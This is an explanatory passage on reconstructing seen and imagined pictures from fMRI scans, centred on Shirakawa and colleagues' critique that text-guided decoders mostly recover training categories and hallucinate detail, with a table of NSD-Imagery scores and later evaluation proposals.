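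With several photographs, geometry alone can determine much of a scene, but learned priors still strongly influence the result. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) finds strong signs that three reconstruction networks, DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3, match points between pictures as classical methods do. Their priors make them robust when the input is disturbed, but also cause hallucinations.

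### Pictures decoded from brain scans

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. To reconstruct what a person is looking at, researchers usually train a regression to predict image features from the voxel values, then pass those features to a program that produces a picture. Nobody has an exact forward model that predicts voxel values from an image, and the data are noisy, so most of the detail in a realistic picture has to come from a source other than the scan.

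In 2023 several groups reported strikingly realistic reconstructions of pictures from brain scans. They used text-to-image generators and the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), in which eight people each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, reran two of these methods, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and one called Brain-Diffuser. Both learn to predict the features of each photograph's written captions. In testing, they predict these features from brain activity alone, and a diffusion model draws a matching picture, starting from a rough image also decoded from brain activity.

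On NSD, Brain-Diffuser reproduced the subject and most of the layout of the test photographs, and the other method mostly captured the subject. Shirakawa and colleagues then applied both to Deeprecon, an older dataset with 1,200 training photographs. Its test images are 50 photographs from categories absent from training and 40 artificial images, including simple geometric shapes. Both methods still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the test images much less, and even plain shapes came out as realistic objects. An older method, iCNN, which predicts the inner features of an image-recognition network instead of text features, gave recognisable results on both datasets.

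Deeprecon has fewer brain recordings than NSD, about 8,000 per person compared with 30,000, which could explain part of the drop. The laboratory that wrote the critique also created Deeprecon and iCNN. A test within NSD avoids both problems. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the caption features of the NSD photographs and found about 40 clusters, many of them describable in a single word, such as airplane, giraffe or tennis. The training and test photographs shared these clusters, and many test photographs closely matched a training photograph in both subject and composition.

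They then removed one cluster at a time from training and tested on the photographs in it. As a control, they removed the same number of photographs regardless of cluster. With the cluster missing, the predicted features moved towards other clusters, much as the phone was reconstructed as a chair. For many clusters, none of the predictions matched the correct cluster.

### Plausible pictures from shuffled data

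Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it. To find out how much this selection contributes, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values separately across the test photographs, which destroyed any link between a scan and its photograph. They ran the shuffled data through the trained pipeline, generated five pictures each time and kept the best. Some of the results still looked like convincing reconstructions.

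Arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose shuffled data make the pipeline draw one of 40 equally common subjects at random. The chance that at least one of five pictures has the right subject is

1 − (39/40)⁵ ≈ 0.12.

That gives about 119 matches among 1,000 test photographs, more than enough to fill a figure. Shirakawa and colleagues illustrate the effect with examples rather than a success rate, so their test does not show that the method ignores the brain data, only that attractive examples are not evidence that it uses that data. Takagi and Nishimoto later changed their procedure to show three pictures chosen at random from the five.

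A common numerical score has a similar weakness. Pairwise identification checks whether a reconstruction is closer to the true picture than to another test picture, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose a method recovers only the category, the test set has k equally common categories, and the method always distinguishes pictures from different categories. Its expected score is

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k).

A method that recognises only a picture's category, and nothing else about the picture, gets a pairwise score of 75% with two categories, 95% with ten and nearly 99% with 40. In the test with missing clusters, pairwise scores often stayed above 50% even when the method never found the right cluster.

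A harder version of the test compared each prediction with the true features and with those of all 8,859 training photographs. Predictions of the features that Brain-Diffuser uses almost never identified the true photograph, while predictions of some of iCNN's features did moderately well.

### Output dimension collapse

The tendency of predictions to fall back on the training clusters follows from the regression itself. If y₁ to y_N are the feature lists of the N training photographs, the prediction for a new scan is always

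m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where the weights m depend on the scan. Every prediction is therefore a mixture of training features. If the training features vary in only a few ways, so do the predictions. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

Suppose two features describe a picture, and the scan contains both without any noise. The first is 1 for outdoor scenes and −1 for indoor ones, and the second is 1 if there is an animal and −1 if there is none. The training photographs show only giraffes on grassland, (1, 1), and empty kitchens, (−1, −1), and any mixture of these has two equal numbers. When the person looks at a cat on a sofa, (−1, 1), the regression returns (0, 0), which is halfway between indoors and outdoors and halfway between animal and no animal.

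The scan contained the information, whereas in the two-pixel example the instrument never measured the second pixel. The regression cannot tell the two features apart because they never varied separately in its training examples. Adding photographs of empty streets, (1, −1), to the training set lets the regression predict the cat on the sofa almost exactly, although it still has no examples of indoor animals.

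Mixtures of the thousands of different photographs in a real dataset can in principle reach almost any combination of features, but noise limits them. If the photographs within each group differ a little in the missing direction, with variance 0.01, and the scan has noise of variance 0.1, the best factor for that direction is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), by the same rule that applied to noisy knee scans. The regression keeps only about 9% of what makes the cat on the sofa unusual.

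Shirakawa and colleagues tested the remedy in a simulation. They generated features in clusters, computed artificial brain data from them with a linear formula plus noise, trained a regression, and tested whether it could place examples from a new cluster. With few training clusters it never did. Its accuracy improved as they added clusters, until it did as well on new clusters as on familiar ones. The training set always had 500,000 examples, so the improvement came from variety rather than quantity. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, and was far smaller than the number needed to fill the whole space of possible features.

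The simulation assumes that brain activity contains every feature in linear form. Real scans may lack some features, and no choice of training photographs would recover them. A 2008 experiment suggests that the principle can hold in practice, at least for simple images. Miyawaki and colleagues showed people 400 random black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 squares and trained separate decoders for small regions of the picture. The decoders could then reconstruct crosses and letters that were not among the training patterns. Each square in the random patterns varied independently, so the decoders could not rely on categories.

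### Giving the generator the right answer

Even perfect decoding would not guarantee a faithful picture. Shirakawa and colleagues computed the true features of each test photograph and passed them to the generator in place of features decoded from brain scans. This recovery check measures the best result that a method could reach. Both text-guided methods returned pictures with the right subject that looked different from the original, while iCNN's pictures came close to the original.

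The check also shows which features cause the loss. Brain-Diffuser uses one set of features for the rough starting image and another, from the CLIP model, for the final picture. The photographs could be reproduced well from the first set alone, but not from the CLIP features alone. A caption such as "a giraffe standing by a tree" fits countless photographs, so the generator has to invent the rest. When Shirakawa and colleagues checked the recognition network behind iCNN, they could recover a photograph reasonably well from about the 11th of its 19 layers, and from the 15th with a generator trained on photographs.

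A method fails the recovery check if its features do not contain enough of the picture, regardless of the brain data. It fails the cluster test if the regression cannot predict features outside the training clusters, however good the generator is. The two text-guided methods failed both, and Shirakawa and colleagues describe their output as a blend of classification and hallucination.

### How the field responded

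The replies have mostly been new tests. One group built NSD-Imagery, in which the eight NSD participants looked at and later imagined simple shapes and photographed scenes. To score a decoder, people compared two of its reconstructions, one from the target's brain pattern and one from a different pattern, and chose which looked more like the target. Because both came from the same method, a generator's realism gives no advantage. Zhang, Liang and Zhou compiled the published results in *Seeing Without Seeing* (November 2026), a review of mental-imagery reconstruction. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, with 50% as chance.

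| Method | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| MindEye1 | 79.3 | 71.0 | 89.3 | 82.3 |
| MindEye2 | 75.5 | 50.2 | 90.6 | 64.8 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8 | 68.2 | 88.5 | 82.7 |
| iCNN | 75.9 | 66.8 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 48.3 |

The method of Takagi and Nishimoto did no better than chance overall, which supports the suspicion about its selected examples. Brain-Diffuser did much better than chance, even on shapes, so its output does depend on what the person saw, although the critique was right that the realism of its images proves little.

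The first and third columns also support the explanation based on training clusters. Five of the six scenes come from the usual NSD test set, which resembles the training photographs, but none of the shapes do. The four methods that use modern generators and beat chance scored 7 to 17 points higher on scenes than on shapes, while iCNN scored slightly higher on shapes. With only six shapes and six scenes, the size of these gaps is uncertain.

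Imagined pictures are harder to decode because the brain signal is weaker and the decoders learned only from pictures that people were looking at. MindEye2 had the best score on scenes that people saw, but dropped to chance on imagined shapes. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against judging a decoder for imagery by its results on seen pictures. They found that in every study that scored an imagined picture against a true image, the person was recalling a picture shown earlier. A decoder that recovers only the category can score well on such a task, and nobody has yet run a comparable test on something a person made up.

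Zhang and colleagues propose a quantitative version of the shuffled-data test. They run the same pipeline on the scan from another trial and subtract the resulting score from the original one. For example, if a method scores 80% with the right scan and 65% with a scan of some other picture, 15 of its 30 points above chance depend on the brain data. If the other scan comes from a different picture of the same category and the score remains 80%, the method has recovered only the category. Nobody has yet validated the measure on independent data.

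They also checked ten published studies against a list of ten things to report. None of the studies reported a recovery check or the overlap between training and test pictures, and only one fully reported a control like the shuffled data. Several of the studies are older than the critique, and one person scored each paper, so the count reflects reporting habits more than the quality of the work.

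Evaluation of new decoders for seen pictures has changed less. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) reports mostly pairwise identification on NSD, and *Neurons++* (2026) keeps the usual NSD test photographs so that its results remain comparable with earlier ones. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) adds Deeprecon and NSD-Imagery. Another drawback of the NSD photographs is that they come from a public collection that developers may have used to train the generators, so the generators may already contain some of the test pictures.

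*Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) decodes pictures while the person is still in the scanner. Its stimuli, mostly from NSD, include 31 pairs of very similar pictures, such as two lighthouses. A decoder that only recognises the category could not tell them apart, so these pairs would test whether a decoder recovers more than the category, which the standard scores miss. The team collected them for future work and has not yet analysed them separately.
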